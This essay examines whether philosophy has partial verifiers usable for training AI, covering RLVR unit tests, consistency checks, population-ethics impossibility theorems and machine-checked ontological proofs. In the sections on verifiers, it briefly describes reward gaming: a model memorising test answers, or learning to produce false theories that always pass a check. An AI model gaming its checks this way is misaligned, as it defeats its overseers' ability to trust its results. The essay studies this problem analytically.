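# Partial verification in philosophy: consistency, counterexamples and convergence

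## The claim that philosophy lacks feedback

A verifier is any procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed answer or argument. Examples include the answer key to an exam and a program that checks a mathematical proof line by line. A partial verifier catches some errors but cannot by itself establish that an answer is right. A spelling checker, for instance, will accept a correctly spelt letter even if every statement in it is false.

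Philosophers have many ways to partially verify their work. They check whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises, whether a set of claims can all be true together, and whether a general principle has absurd implications in an imagined case. A theory of knowledge or of right action can pass all these checks and still be false, and there is usually no experiment or proof that would settle whether it is true.

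AI models have improved fastest at work that a program can check, especially coding and mathematics. Some writers on AI expect philosophy to lag because its answers can't be checked this way, and fear that powerful AI systems will then act on bad answers to questions about ethics, consciousness or rational choice.

### How a verifier trains a model

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check provides the score. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how this works for language models. The model writes several answers to each of many questions, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the answers that passed the check more likely. The program then returns to the same questions,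 sometimes hundreds or thousands of times.

One of Lambert's examples is a request for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, from the sequence 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, ..., in which each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. The verifier consists of three unit tests, which run the code on inputs whose correct outputs the tester already knows. The function must return 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10. The reward is 1 if it passes all three tests and 0 otherwise, and nobody has to read the code to assign it.

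*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, raises in passing the question of whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs for medical experiments. The same model can write an essay on this as quickly as it can write a function, but the essay cannot be checked against a known answer, as the function can be by testing that an input of 10 gives 55. A program could confirm that the essay addresses the question, keeps to a word limit and perhaps does not contradict itself, but careful essays for "yes" and for "no" might both pass. Where quality is a matter of judgement, developers have an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model scores answers by predicting which ones people prefer.

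Although the reward in the coding case is either 1 or 0, the three unit tests are only a partial verifier. A function that stored the answers 0, 1 and 55 would earn full reward but be useless for almost every other input. The tests also don't check running time on large inputs. Lambert's sample solution is correct, but it calls itself twice at each step, so computing the hundredth Fibonacci number would take about 10²¹ calls, or tens of thousands of years at a billion calls a second.

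RLVR also does not depend on an answer key. Lambert, who was on the team that coined the term, recalls that they first meant to call the method "reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards." They dropped the name because code can be right in many different ways, and a test can accept any of them without anyone having written the solution beforehand. So the lack of an agreed list of right answers in philosophy does not show that it cannot have verifiers. A trainer needs a procedure that separates better answers from worse ones often enough to be worth following.

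### The argument in three steps

The pessimistic case about AI and philosophy runs like this:

1. AI improves fastest at tasks where people or programs can check the outputs cheaply and reliably.
2. Nobody can check philosophical outputs cheaply and reliably.
3. So AI will improve more slowly at philosophy than at engineering.

The best-known form of the first premise is the AI researcher Jason Wei's claim, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei lists five conditions for verifiability: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many can be checked at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made much the same point in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025)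 reposted that November. Karpathy described a task as verifiable to the extent that an AI can "practice" it, which requires fresh attempts, a great many of them, and a score for each. In a year-end review, which Willison (2025) quoted in December, Karpathy named reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) as the major new stage of training that arrived in 2025.

Wei's own evidence is weaker than the word "law" suggests. Wei notes that AI has solved most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. But Wei also remarks that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular, so there are few on which anyone could see AI do badly. The change in training methods is better evidence, since the gains from RLVR came first in mathematics and code, where checks were available.

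*AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (Wei Dai, 2024) compares philosophy to drawing hands, which image generators of the time drew with four or six fingers. Dai thought the problem with hands was ultimately not very hard, because anyone can see at a glance that a hand is wrong, and later added a note that generated hands had become much better. Dai argues that philosophy shares what made hands difficult, such as a scarcity of good examples in the training data, but that people can't quickly recognize when it is done badly, as they can with hands.

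The conclusion follows from the premises only if nothing else makes up for the missing checks. Bentham's Bulldog doubts this assumption in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest essay for the research group Forethought. Evolution selected for reproduction rather than true philosophical beliefs, and a general capacity to reason came along with it. Training on code and mathematics might likewise produce philosophical ability as a by-product, though Bentham's Bulldog allows that it might equally well produce a perfectly coherent reasoner stuck with bad starting points. Lambert reports that gains from RLVR carry over to some domains outside the training questions, but whether philosophy is one of them is an empirical question. The following sections mainly test the second premise, which concerns the separate question of whether philosophy has feedback of its own.

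### Three versions of the second premise

People who say that philosophy lacks feedback mean different things by it. Bentham's Bulldog puts it most bluntly, writing that the answers to philosophical questions are "generally unverifiable", but still gives perhaps 60% odds that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Bentham's Bulldog reasons that people already know many things they cannot verify, such as that stars too distant ever to be seen again still exist, and that the universe is billions of years old and did not begin five minutes ago with false traces of a past.

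These examples show that we can know things we can't verify. But they are unusually easy cases, in which hardly anyone disagrees and there is no good reason to propose the rival hypothesis. A trainer who wants to reward good answers about animal experiments gets little help from questions about vanished stars, where the good answers are obvious.

Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and digital currency, has written for years on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. Dai's version of the claim comes from a 2025 discussion under the essay *The stakes of AI moral status* on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI safety takes place. It is more sweeping in that Dai suggested the lack of "clear and quick feedback from reality" may be what makes a problem philosophical. Dai's example was the question of what one ought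 to value for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. The version is also milder, because Dai thinks people can probably make progress on such questions, though only very slowly.

Taken as a definition, this makes the second premise automatically true, and so not very informative. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* describes how a question stops counting as philosophy once inquirers succeed in turning it into a formal field of study. Physics began as natural philosophy, economics grew out of moral philosophy, and psychology grew out of the philosophy of mind. If philosophy loses each question as soon as someone finds a way to check the answers, it will always look like a subject without checks. A fair test has to fix the questions first, for example by taking those that philosophers now work on, such as what knowledge is, how to choose under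 uncertainty or what people owe to animals. It can then look at which checks apply to each.

Dai made this point earlier, in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), by comparing how debates end in mathematics and philosophy. In mathematics, Dai writes, a proof can settle any debate, perhaps after another round or two of finding and repairing flaws. Dai compares this with NP, the class of computational problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check however long it took to find. In philosophy, people put forward ideas, then arguments, counterarguments and replies, and potentially no fixed number of rounds would be enough to settle every question.

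The same essay also compares philosophy to an abstract computer that Jürgen Schmidhuber described. An ordinary Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, prints its answer and stops. Schmidhuber's version can revise what it has printed, and it counts as having solved a problem if it settles on the correct answer after finitely many changes, even if it runs forever. An observer never learns whether the current answer is final. If philosophy works like this, it could be converging on the truth and still be useless as a verifier, because RLVR needs a score at the end of every attempt. Dai offers this as an analogy and has no proof that philosophy works this way. The analogy also leaves open the possibility that an endless debate might permanently eliminate some positions along the way, as a partial verifier would.

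Carlsmith holds that philosophy, and ethics above all, never gets the empirical feedback available for other kinds of reasoning. Much valuable reasoning is hard to check at the time, and Carlsmith's examples include predictions about the course of AI and arguments that a new AI system is safe to release. But one can grade a model's forecasting on questions that have since resolved, or on short-range ones that soon will, and one can test a way of arguing for safety on systems where a mistake would do little harm. In ethics, one can observe how moral opinion shifts and where it settles, but this doesn't show whether the settled opinion is right. Wei's first condition conflates agreement with truth, since it is called "objective truth" but is defined as everyone agreeing what good solutions are.

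Carlsmith also raises the possibility that some philosophical questions have no objectively correct answer, only the answer that humans would endorse after reflection. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if moral truth consists in facts about what people would value under certain conditions, then it is at least the kind of thing one could discover by studying people. Carlsmith would presumably reply that these facts are complicated and that people understand their own methods of reflection poorly, so a check that is possible in principle may be far from available in practice.

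Carlsmith also does not accept all of the three-step argument. In the essay, he predicts that sufficiently advanced AIs will probably become capable of good philosophy by default, though the timing could matter. He thinks the main difficulty is getting them to use that capability as people would want, and he proposes methods for doing so. Dai doubts these methods are enough.

### Whether useful philosophy needs contact with reality

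The 2025 discussion on LessWrong contains the most direct attack on the idea that philosophers can make progress without feedback. Dai had complained that almost nobody was working to make humans or AIs more competent at philosophy. Another participant responded with a challenge from Connor Leahy, who runs an AI company. In the comments on Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Leahy had asked what kind of question anyone can make progress on without constant contact with reality. He argued that people reason very badly in long abstract chains. Physicists build particle accelerators to get evidence, and he thought people who want to understand the human condition should expect to do something equivalent, such as founding institutions or building technology. Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify and who had ever succeeded that way. Leahy named practical decision-making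 and a clearer view of one's own values, but did not name a standard philosophical problem that anyone had solved this way.

The participant in 2025 went further and said useful philosophy is impossible without such contact. Dai had cited the abolition of slavery and the rise of liberalism and communism as cases of philosophy changing policy. The participant replied that each was a response to an observable evil: slavery itself, the wars of religion, and early industrial working conditions. On this view, problems without feedback would stay unsolved until somebody found a way to get it, which might be possible for consciousness. If people could one day move their minds into artificial brains, they could try different designs and see which physical features give rise to experience.

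Dai did not think that this experiment would settle the question. Some philosophers deny that there are qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the look of red. Their successors could respond to the results by saying that the features in question produce only *reports* of experience, so the choice between interpretations would remain. This seems right, and it applies well beyond consciousness. Feedback from the world can rule out some theories without settling what philosophers were arguing about.

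On values, the participant conceded that cultural evolution gives only slow and loose feedback, and held that there is no objective way to pick the best set of values within the range it permits. Dai then asked what feedback from reality could decide between the claim that questions without feedback can only have arbitrary answers and the claim that there is some other, slower way to answer them. If none could, the first claim is arbitrary by its own standard. Dai compared it to logical positivism, an early twentieth-century doctrine that also seems to fail its own test. The doctrine holds that a statement has meaning only if it is true by definition or can be tested by observation.

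The reply is a strong objection to the claim that philosophy is impossible without feedback, since that claim is itself philosophy. It is weaker against the more modest claim that philosophy without feedback is unreliable. The participant pointed to evidence bearing on that claim, namely philosophy's record and the lack of agreement that its big questions have been solved. Dai answered more personally, saying that when Dai seemed to make progress, or saw others make it, the activity looked like what philosophers ordinarily do.

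At the end of the exchange, the participant quoted several lines from Dai's own work, including the remark that humanity has tried for thousands of years to solve some philosophical problems without reaching final solutions, and another about values that humans in fact seem to have. The participant said these already counted as taking in feedback from reality, so perhaps the two did not disagree much. If feedback is defined that broadly, nearly every philosopher gets it, because nearly every philosopher argues from some fact about people or the world. A trainer of AI models needs a narrower kind of feedback, a score for a particular answer soon after someone gives it, and this can be missing even when the broad kind is plentiful.

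A third participant in the same thread claimed that philosophers can refute a position only by showing that it contradicts itself, and that they rarely manage to. Such a test is still a verifier, though a poor one, because it rules out a few bad answers and gives no information about the rest. How poor it is, and whether philosophers have better ones, are questions of degree.

### Four properties of a verifier

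To compare a unit test with a logician, or with a panel of professors, one needs to know four things about each.

Coverage is the range of errors that a verifier can detect. The Fibonacci tests covered three inputs and did not measure speed. Gaps in coverage may be harder to see in philosophy. A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* proposed building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and comparing them with one another and with human reasoning. Dai objected that the models might fail on whole classes of problems that nobody would think to test for, because nobody had yet realized they existed.

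A verifier's false rejection rate is the share of good answers it rejects, and its false acceptance rate is the share of bad answers it accepts. The two rates can differ enormously. Lambert describes a program that marks mathematics by looking for the final number inside a box. Such a program will reject a correct solution if the writer forgot the box, and will accept a correct number reached by faulty reasoning. Wei's condition of low noise covers both errors, which is convenient for coding but misleading for philosophy, where a check might make one error rarely and the other very often.

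Verification can take both money and time. Unit tests take seconds and can be run by the thousand. At the other extreme, Wei places claims such as the merits of a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can invent in a moment but which would take years to test. A subject that is slow or expensive to verify today may become easier to verify, because work done in advance can reduce the work of later checks. Once somebody has written an answer key or a thorough set of tests, each further check takes almost no time or money.

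The last property is how reliable a verifier remains when a system is trained to pass it. A check that works on honest attempts may fail against a model that has had many chances to find its weak points. Such a model could find the function that stores 0, 1 and 55. Lambert considers the usual checks in mathematics and code fairly robust to this kind of training. Dai, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, doubts that human evaluation would be safe against a system that can optimize at a superhuman level.

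Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much the error rates matter. Suppose that a theory has a 10% chance of being true. It faces a test that every true theory passes, so the false rejection rate is zero, but 80% of false theories pass too. The theory passes. Its probability is now

P(true | pass) = (1 × 0.10) / (1 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.10 / 0.82 ≈ 0.12

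or about 12%. The same sum in whole numbers: of 1,000 such theories, 100 are true and 900 false; all of the true ones pass, and so do 720 of the false ones; so 100 of the 820 survivors are true. If a trainer used this test as the reward in RLVR, and one in ten of a model's answers was right to begin with, then 88% of the rewards would go to wrong answers.

Although passing the test is almost no evidence for a theory, failing it is strong evidence against one. No true theory fails, so any theory that does is certainly false, and the test removes 180 of the 900 false theories. Even if it wrongly rejected 2% of true theories, a theory that failed would have only about a 1% probability of being true.

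Repeated passes raise a theory's probability slowly. A theory that started at 10% would reach even odds after passing ten tests of this quality, but only if the tests were independent, so that a false theory that passed one was no more likely than any other false theory to pass the next. A single pass on a stricter test would raise the probability much more, to 36% if the test accepted 20% of false theories and to 92% if it accepted 1%. If training teaches a model to produce false theories that always pass, the false acceptance rate for its output rises to 100%, and a pass leaves the probability at 10%.

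## What checks of validity and consistency can show

Here is a short argument on the question of using pigs in medical experiments:

1. It is wrong to kill any animal that can suffer in order to gain medical knowledge.
2. Pigs are animals that can suffer.
3. So it is wrong to kill pigs in order to gain medical knowledge.

The argument is valid. *Validity and Soundness*, from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a valid argument as one whose form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A reader can confirm the argument's validity without knowing anything about pigs, since the same argument about oysters would be just as valid. The argument is also sound if both premises are true.

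A set of claims is consistent if they can all be true together. An argument is valid exactly when its premises are inconsistent with the denial of its conclusion. So if a valid argument concludes that killing pigs for medical research is wrong, anyone who accepts its premises and still approves of the killing has contradicted themselves.

A validity check is only a partial verifier of soundness, and it accepts many bad arguments. The University of Colorado's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example with the premises that all philosophy courses are super exciting and all logic courses are philosophy courses, and the conclusion that all logic courses are super exciting. The argument is valid even if logic courses are not exciting. A writer can also make any argument valid by adding the premise "if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion", or by listing the conclusion among the premises.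 The check sometimes rejects good arguments too. For example, an argument that relies on pigs being animals fails if it says only that "pigs can suffer" without stating that they are animals.

### Turning an argument around

A transplant surgeon who is certain that some lethal experiments on pigs are justified can agree that the argument is valid and conclude that its first premise is false. Logicians call the original direction of reasoning modus ponens (if P then Q; P; so Q) and the surgeon's direction modus tollens (if P then Q; not Q; so not P). Hence the saying that one person's modus ponens is another's modus tollens. Williamson (2022), in *One philosopher's modus ponens is another's modus tollens*, calls this "the bane of philosophy" because it leaves many arguments unable to persuade. *One Man's Modus Ponens* treats the move as a generalization of reductio ad absurdum, the method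 of refuting a claim by deriving something absurd from it. However, people disagree about what is absurd. For example, W. V. Quine argued that there is no absolute fact about what our words refer to. Hilary Putnam used a similar argument but took the conclusion as a refutation of the view of reality that led to it.

A valid argument still constrains both sides, because its conclusion cannot be less probable than its premises taken together. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that both premises about pigs are true must give the conclusion at least 80%, and the surgeon who gives the conclusion 5% can give the premises together no more than 5%. Either position is permissible, but it is unreasonable to give the premises 80% and the conclusion 5%. People often hold such combinations until somebody sets out the argument.

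### One combination in sixteen

Four claims that cannot all be true, but are otherwise independent, have 16 combinations of true and false, one of which the inconsistency rules out. If all 16 were equally likely beforehand, each claim had a probability of 50%. Each is now true in seven of the remaining 15, so its probability is about 47%, and we have learned very little about which claims are true.

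The effect is much larger when the excluded combination is the one people believed. Suppose a philosopher was 95% confident of each claim and treated the four as independent. The probability that all were true was then 0.95⁴, or about 81.5%. Once the philosopher learns that they can't all be true, the probability of each claim drops to

(0.950 − 0.815) / (1 − 0.815) ≈ 0.73

or about 73%. There is now a 92% chance that exactly one of the four is false, and the philosopher has no clue which one.

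### A theorem about populations

The best examples of this situation come from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Much of the field concerns what Derek Parfit in 1984 called the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger imaginable population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. Most people at first think this must be false.

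Gustaf Arrhenius, a philosopher at Stockholm University, has proved a series of theorems about what it takes to avoid it, including one in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011). Thomas (2016), in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives compact proofs of six of them. The second is the easiest to follow. In plain words, its four conditions are:

- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and within each everyone is equally well off, the one with the higher welfare is better.
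- Dominance Addition: if everyone in an equally well-off population becomes better off, and extra people with lives worth living come into existence, the result is at least as good as before.
- Inequality Aversion: if a group of well-off people drops to some lower level, this can be made good by raising enough worse-off people up to that same level.
- Avoidance of the Repugnant Conclusion.

The conflict appears in an example where welfare level 100 is an excellent life and levels 1, 2 and 3 are lives barely worth living. The first population has ten billion people at level 100. In the second, those people are at level 101 and a huge number of additional people are at level 1. By Dominance Addition, the second is at least as good as the first. The third has the same people as the second, all at level 2. By Inequality Aversion, it is at least as good as the second, provided the added group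 is large enough. The fourth has the same people at level 3, which Egalitarian Dominance counts as an improvement. This vast population at level 3 is therefore better than ten billion people at level 100, which is the Repugnant Conclusion.

In the second step, ten billion people lose 99 levels each, and each of the added people gains one. Someone who added up gains and losses would need 990 billion added people to offset the losses. Inequality Aversion requires only that some number be enough, so a reader who thinks 990 billion is far too few can use a larger number.

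The proof also assumes transitivity, the principle that if outcome A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Without it, the three steps would not show how the first population compares with the last. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) describes the general pattern as a cycle, in which the principles require each state of the world to be better than the next, and the last to be better than the first. No way of scoring outcomes can satisfy all of these principles.

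A few simple theories show that any three of the four conditions can be true together. Total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by the sum of everyone's welfare, satisfies the first three but implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Average utilitarianism violates only Dominance Addition, because adding many people at level 1 lowers the average. A theory that ranked populations by the welfare of their best-off member would violate only Inequality Aversion, and a theory on which all populations are equally good would violate only Egalitarian Dominance. So although the theorem is a settled result, a philosopher who accepts it still has to decide which condition to give up.

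### The ways out and their costs

*The Repugnant Conclusion*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts the responses into eight kinds, most of which amount to rejecting one of the theorem's conditions or its assumption of transitivity.

Several theories give up Dominance Addition. One is average utilitarianism, but it also ranks a world with one person in constant torture below a world with millions of people in only slightly less severe torture. Critical-level theories subtract a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding up, so a life adds value only if its welfare is above that amount. If the critical level is 5, then 1,000 people at level 3 contribute 1,000 × (3 − 5) = −2,000, while ten people in torment at level −100 contribute 10 × (−100 − 5) = −1,050. On this theory, it would be better to add the ten tormented people than the thousand whose lives are worth living.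 Arrhenius calls this the Sadistic Conclusion. Theories on which each extra good life adds less value than the one before can have the same implication. Fred Feldman proposed adjusting pleasure for what people deserve. If everyone deserves 100 units, the life of someone who gets one unit has a value of −49, so adding a crowd of such people makes the world worse.

Others reject Inequality Aversion. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), Parfit defended a strong form of lexical superiority, the view that some amount of a higher good outweighs any amount of a lower one. He had earlier imagined that people lose Mozart's music in the first step down from excellent lives, Haydn's in the next, and so on until they have only "muzak and potatoes", no quantity of which could be as good as what they lost. This view runs into trouble because one can go from the best days of a life to the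 worst by changes as slight as a pinprick. Arrhenius showed that if some number of the best days is better than any number of the worst, then somewhere along the way there are two kinds of day that differ only marginally, yet some number of the better kind is better than any number of the other.

A philosopher could keep all four conditions by giving up transitivity, for example by counting only the people who exist in both of the outcomes compared. On this view, each step of the proof holds, but if the original ten billion are still among the final population, the start ranks above the end, because their welfare has fallen from 100 to 3. However, Arrhenius points out that the theorems can be restated in terms of what a person ought to choose, without using transitivity. The conditions then lead to a situation in which every available action is forbidden.

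The remaining option is to accept the Repugnant Conclusion. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 philosophers and economists agree that a theory can be adequate without avoiding this conclusion, but they disagree about why. Some think people cannot grasp very large numbers, or that they mistake lives barely worth living for bad ones. Some read the impossibility theorems as strong arguments that the conclusion is true. They quote Parfit, who wrote in 2017 that it had been a mistake to reject strong arguments merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible. Applied strictly, Parfit's point would also rule out the surgeon's reply about pigs.

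Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion does not solve the problem, because the theorem in Arrhenius's 2011 paper replaces the ban on it with a ban on a worse one, the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Here the larger population contains any number of people with terrible lives, as well as the many whose lives are barely worth living, and it is still better than the population with excellent lives. Total utilitarianism implies this too. Arrhenius also replaces Dominance Addition with weaker principles. One is that there is some number of terrible lives such that adding them is never better than adding any number of lives worth living. Another is that a slight gain to one person, however badly off, never outweighs raising a sufficiently large number of others from lives barely worth living to excellent ones.

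Simon Knutsson rejects the trade-off in that last principle. Knutsson thinks it would be immoral to favour higher welfare for people whose lives are already good at the expense of someone whose life is bad. A satisfactory theory should therefore not allow the trade-off, and Knutsson calls the theorems "non-issues" for theories that don't. This is modus tollens again, used against a principle that Arrhenius presented as hard to deny.

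In the same paper Arrhenius concludes that our considered moral beliefs are inconsistent and that, since justification arguably requires consistency, we seem forced to say that no moral theory can be justified. The inconsistency follows for anyone who holds all the beliefs in question. But it doesn't follow that no moral theory can be justified, because a theory that drops one of the conditions may be consistent, and the theorem doesn't settle whether there are good reasons to drop it.

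The history of this theorem also shows that people can get validity wrong. Thomas found a mistake in the published proof and repaired it, but the repaired result is slightly weaker. Arrhenius had claimed that one background population of unaffected people would produce the unwelcome conclusion regardless of how many terrible lives there were or how bad they were. In the repaired version, the background population may have to change with the number of terrible lives and how bad they are. Thomas thinks the weaker result is hardly less repugnant, but adds that the difference is not easy to understand. Philosophers can now have a computer check such proofs line by line, though they still have to choose the premises.

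### The preface paradox

In 1965 David Makinson described a case in which an inconsistency, treated so far as proof that something has gone wrong, seems harmless. A historian writes a book, carefully checks each statement in it and believes them all, but apologizes in the preface for the errors that surely remain. The statements in the book and the statement that at least one of them is false cannot all be true. Yet the historian seems more reasonable than one who claims that their book has no mistakes.

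If a historian's book makes 300 independent claims, and the historian is 99% sure of each, the probability that all are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The historian should therefore be about 95% sure that the book contains an error. The 300 claims and the belief that at least one of them is false are each well supported, though together they are inconsistent.

A verifier that rejected every inconsistent set of beliefs would therefore reject this historian and accept one who left out the apology. It would also wrongly reject a philosopher, or an AI model, that carefully answered hundreds of questions and then admitted that some of the answers were probably wrong. This seems to be a reason to consider degrees of confidence instead of treating beliefs as simply held or not held.

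### Coherent degrees of belief

Degrees of belief are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. Someone who is more confident that it will rain than that it will rain or snow, for example, has incoherent degrees of belief. *Dutch-Book Arguments* (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 1996) compares the requirement of coherence with the demand for consistency among all-or-nothing beliefs.

The usual argument for coherence is about betting. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone has a degree of belief of 0.51 in a statement and also 0.51 in its denial. If this person will therefore pay 51 cents for a bet on each that returns a dollar if it wins, a bookmaker can sell them both bets for $1.02. Exactly one bet will win, so the buyer is certain to lose two cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The entry traces the idea to a passing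 remark by Frank Ramsey, and reports continuing debate over what he meant and whether anyone can turn the remark into a cogent argument. One worry is that a person can have beliefs without being willing to bet on them.

The historian's inconsistency is harmless and the one in population ethics is not, because the historian's involves far more claims. If some claims cannot all be true, a coherent person's doubts about them must add up to at least 100%. With the historian's 301 claims, doubt can average as little as a third of a percentage point per claim. Arrhenius's second theorem has only four conditions, so a coherent person who is sure of transitivity can be at most 75% confident in them on average, however obvious each one seemed.

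But coherence doesn't limit how confident someone can be at the start. Suppose that one person begins with even odds that pigs feel pain, and another with odds of one in a million. Both then see the same evidence, which is ten times as likely if pigs feel pain as if they don't. By Bayes' rule, the first is now about 91% confident and the second about 0.001%. Neither has made an error that a bookmaker could exploit. Someone who started at exactly zero would stay there, whatever the evidence. The first two would come to agree if they shared enough evidence favouring one answer, but philosophers often lack such evidence.

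### Whether theories stay consistent by luck

The case for treating consistency as a guide to truth is stronger for large theories than for small ones. A vague theory is easy to keep consistent because it rules out little, while a theory that gives definite answers to hundreds of questions has many chances to contradict itself. Suppose philosophers knew of a hundred inconsistent sets of four claims, with no claim in more than one set. Someone who decided whether to accept each of the 400 claims by tossing a coin would have a 15/16 chance of avoiding any given contradiction, but the chance of avoiding all hundred would be (15/16)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.16%.

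Even careful thinkers can produce inconsistent theories. Gottlob Frege spent years trying to derive arithmetic from a few axioms of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell pointed out that the axioms led to a contradiction. Guesswork would almost never produce a theory that answers a great many questions and survives a long search for contradictions.

This defence is weak because most philosophical theories derive their answers from a few rules rather than at random, and it is easy to find rules that never conflict. Any formula that assigns a number to each population will rank all populations without contradiction. Total utilitarianism does this, as do average utilitarianism and the implausible theory that ranks populations only by how well off their best-off person is. So do critical-level theories, of which there are infinitely many, one for each choice of level. All of these theories are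 detailed and consistent, but they disagree with one another, so at most one can be right.

The continuum hypothesis in mathematics is an even clearer case. It says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that if the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they stay consistent whether one adds this hypothesis or its denial. The two resulting theories contradict each other, though both are about as rich and precise as theories get.

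A consistency check can eliminate half-finished or careless theories, but it gives no reason to prefer one rival over another when all of them pass. It therefore helps little in long-running disputes, which are usually between finished theories.

Agreement among many details is better evidence when the details come from separate sources. If two witnesses who have never met give long accounts of a robbery that match in every detail, the match is unlikely to be luck. A philosophical theory usually comes from one author, or from a school of authors who read one another's work. Such authors remove contradictions as they find them, so their theory would end up consistent whether or not it was true.

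## Putting philosophical arguments into formal languages

Even expert logicians can overlook a contradiction in a short list of axioms for decades. Some philosophers and computer scientists therefore translate arguments into a logical language and use programs to check them for flaws.

The argument about killing pigs for medical knowledge shows how this works. Someone first chooses a logic. First-order logic, which has symbols for "all", "some", "and", "not" and "if", is enough here. They then choose a symbol for each term: P(x) for "x is a pig", A(x) for "x is an animal", S(x) for "x can suffer" and W(x) for "it is wrong to kill x to gain medical knowledge". The two premises become axioms, and the conclusion becomes the statement to prove:

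1. ∀x (A(x) ∧ S(x) → W(x))
2. ∀x (P(x) → A(x) ∧ S(x))
3. ∀x (P(x) → W(x))

Line 1 reads "for every x, if x is an animal and x can suffer, then it is wrong to kill x to gain medical knowledge."

An automated theorem prover searches for a proof of line 3, often by assuming that line 3 is false and deriving a contradiction. A model finder searches for a countermodel, a small imaginary world in which the axioms are true and the conclusion is false. If line 2 left out A(x), the model finder could return a world with a single pig that can suffer, is not an animal and is not wrong to kill. This would show that the argument is invalid as written and which premise is missing. A model finder can also show that axioms are consistent by finding a world in which they are all true. Either program may run out of time without finding an answer. A proof assistant, such as Isabelle or Lean, checks a finished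 proof step by step.

### Gödel's argument for God

A 1970 manuscript by the logician Kurt Gödel contains a short argument that God necessarily exists. Another logician, Dana Scott, wrote a slightly different version. *Automating Gödel's Ontological Proof of God's Existence with Higher-order Automated Theorem Provers*, a 2014 paper by the computer scientists Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, reports the results of giving Scott's version to several programs.

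The argument is about "positive" properties. Gödel did not define these in detail, though he commented that he meant "positive" in a moral and aesthetic sense. Scott's version has five axioms:

- For every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both.
- If a positive property necessarily implies another property, that one is positive too.
- Being God-like is positive. (A God-like being is one that has every positive property.)
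- Positive properties are necessarily positive.
- Necessary existence is positive.

The last axiom relies on two more definitions. An essence of a thing is one of its properties that necessarily implies all the others. A thing has necessary existence if each of its essences necessarily has an instance.

The proof first shows that every positive property could have an instance. If a positive property could not have one, it would trivially imply every property, including its own negation. That negation would then be positive too, which the first axiom rules out. Being God-like is positive, so a God-like being is possible.

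Gödel next argued that being God-like is an essence of any God-like being. Such a being has only positive properties, because if it had any other, the negation of that property would be positive and the being would have both the property and its negation. These properties are necessarily positive, so anything God-like would have them in any possible world. A God-like being also has necessary existence, so in any world with a God-like being, it is necessary that there is one. Gödel had already shown that such a world is possible, and he concluded that God exists in our world, and necessarily.

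Provers at the time could not handle a logic that covers both necessity and "all properties". Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo solved this by treating each sentence as a function that gives "true" or "false" for each possible world. "Necessarily p" then means that p is true in every world that is possible from the current one. Ordinary provers for higher-order logic can work with this translation, since they can already quantify over properties. No prover could get from the axioms to the conclusion in one attempt, but when the researchers supplied the intermediate theorems, at least one prover finished each step in under a second.

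### What the programs found

A model finder called Nitpick took about seven seconds to show that Scott's axioms are consistent, so nobody will refute them by deriving a contradiction. But the axioms are also true if there is only one possible world, it contains only a pebble, and "positive" means "true of the pebble". The pebble then has every positive property and counts as God-like.

Gödel's own version failed the same check. His 1970 definition of a thing's essence doesn't require the thing to have the property. Being a round square is impossible, so it trivially implies every property, and on this definition it is an essence of everything. A thing would then have necessary existence only if there were necessarily a round square, so nothing could have it. But the argument also implies that something could have it, because necessary existence is positive and every positive property could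 have an instance. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2016) that nobody noticed this contradiction from the early 1970s until the prover Leo-II found it in 2013, and that they took a long time to understand the prover's output. According to *A Simplified Variant of Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2022), Scott had added the missing clause because it seemed natural, without knowing that it removed a contradiction.

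This proves that Gödel's 1970 axioms cannot all be true, whatever "positive" means. We learn almost nothing about God from it, because the argument can be repaired by adding one clause, which Gödel had included in an earlier note.

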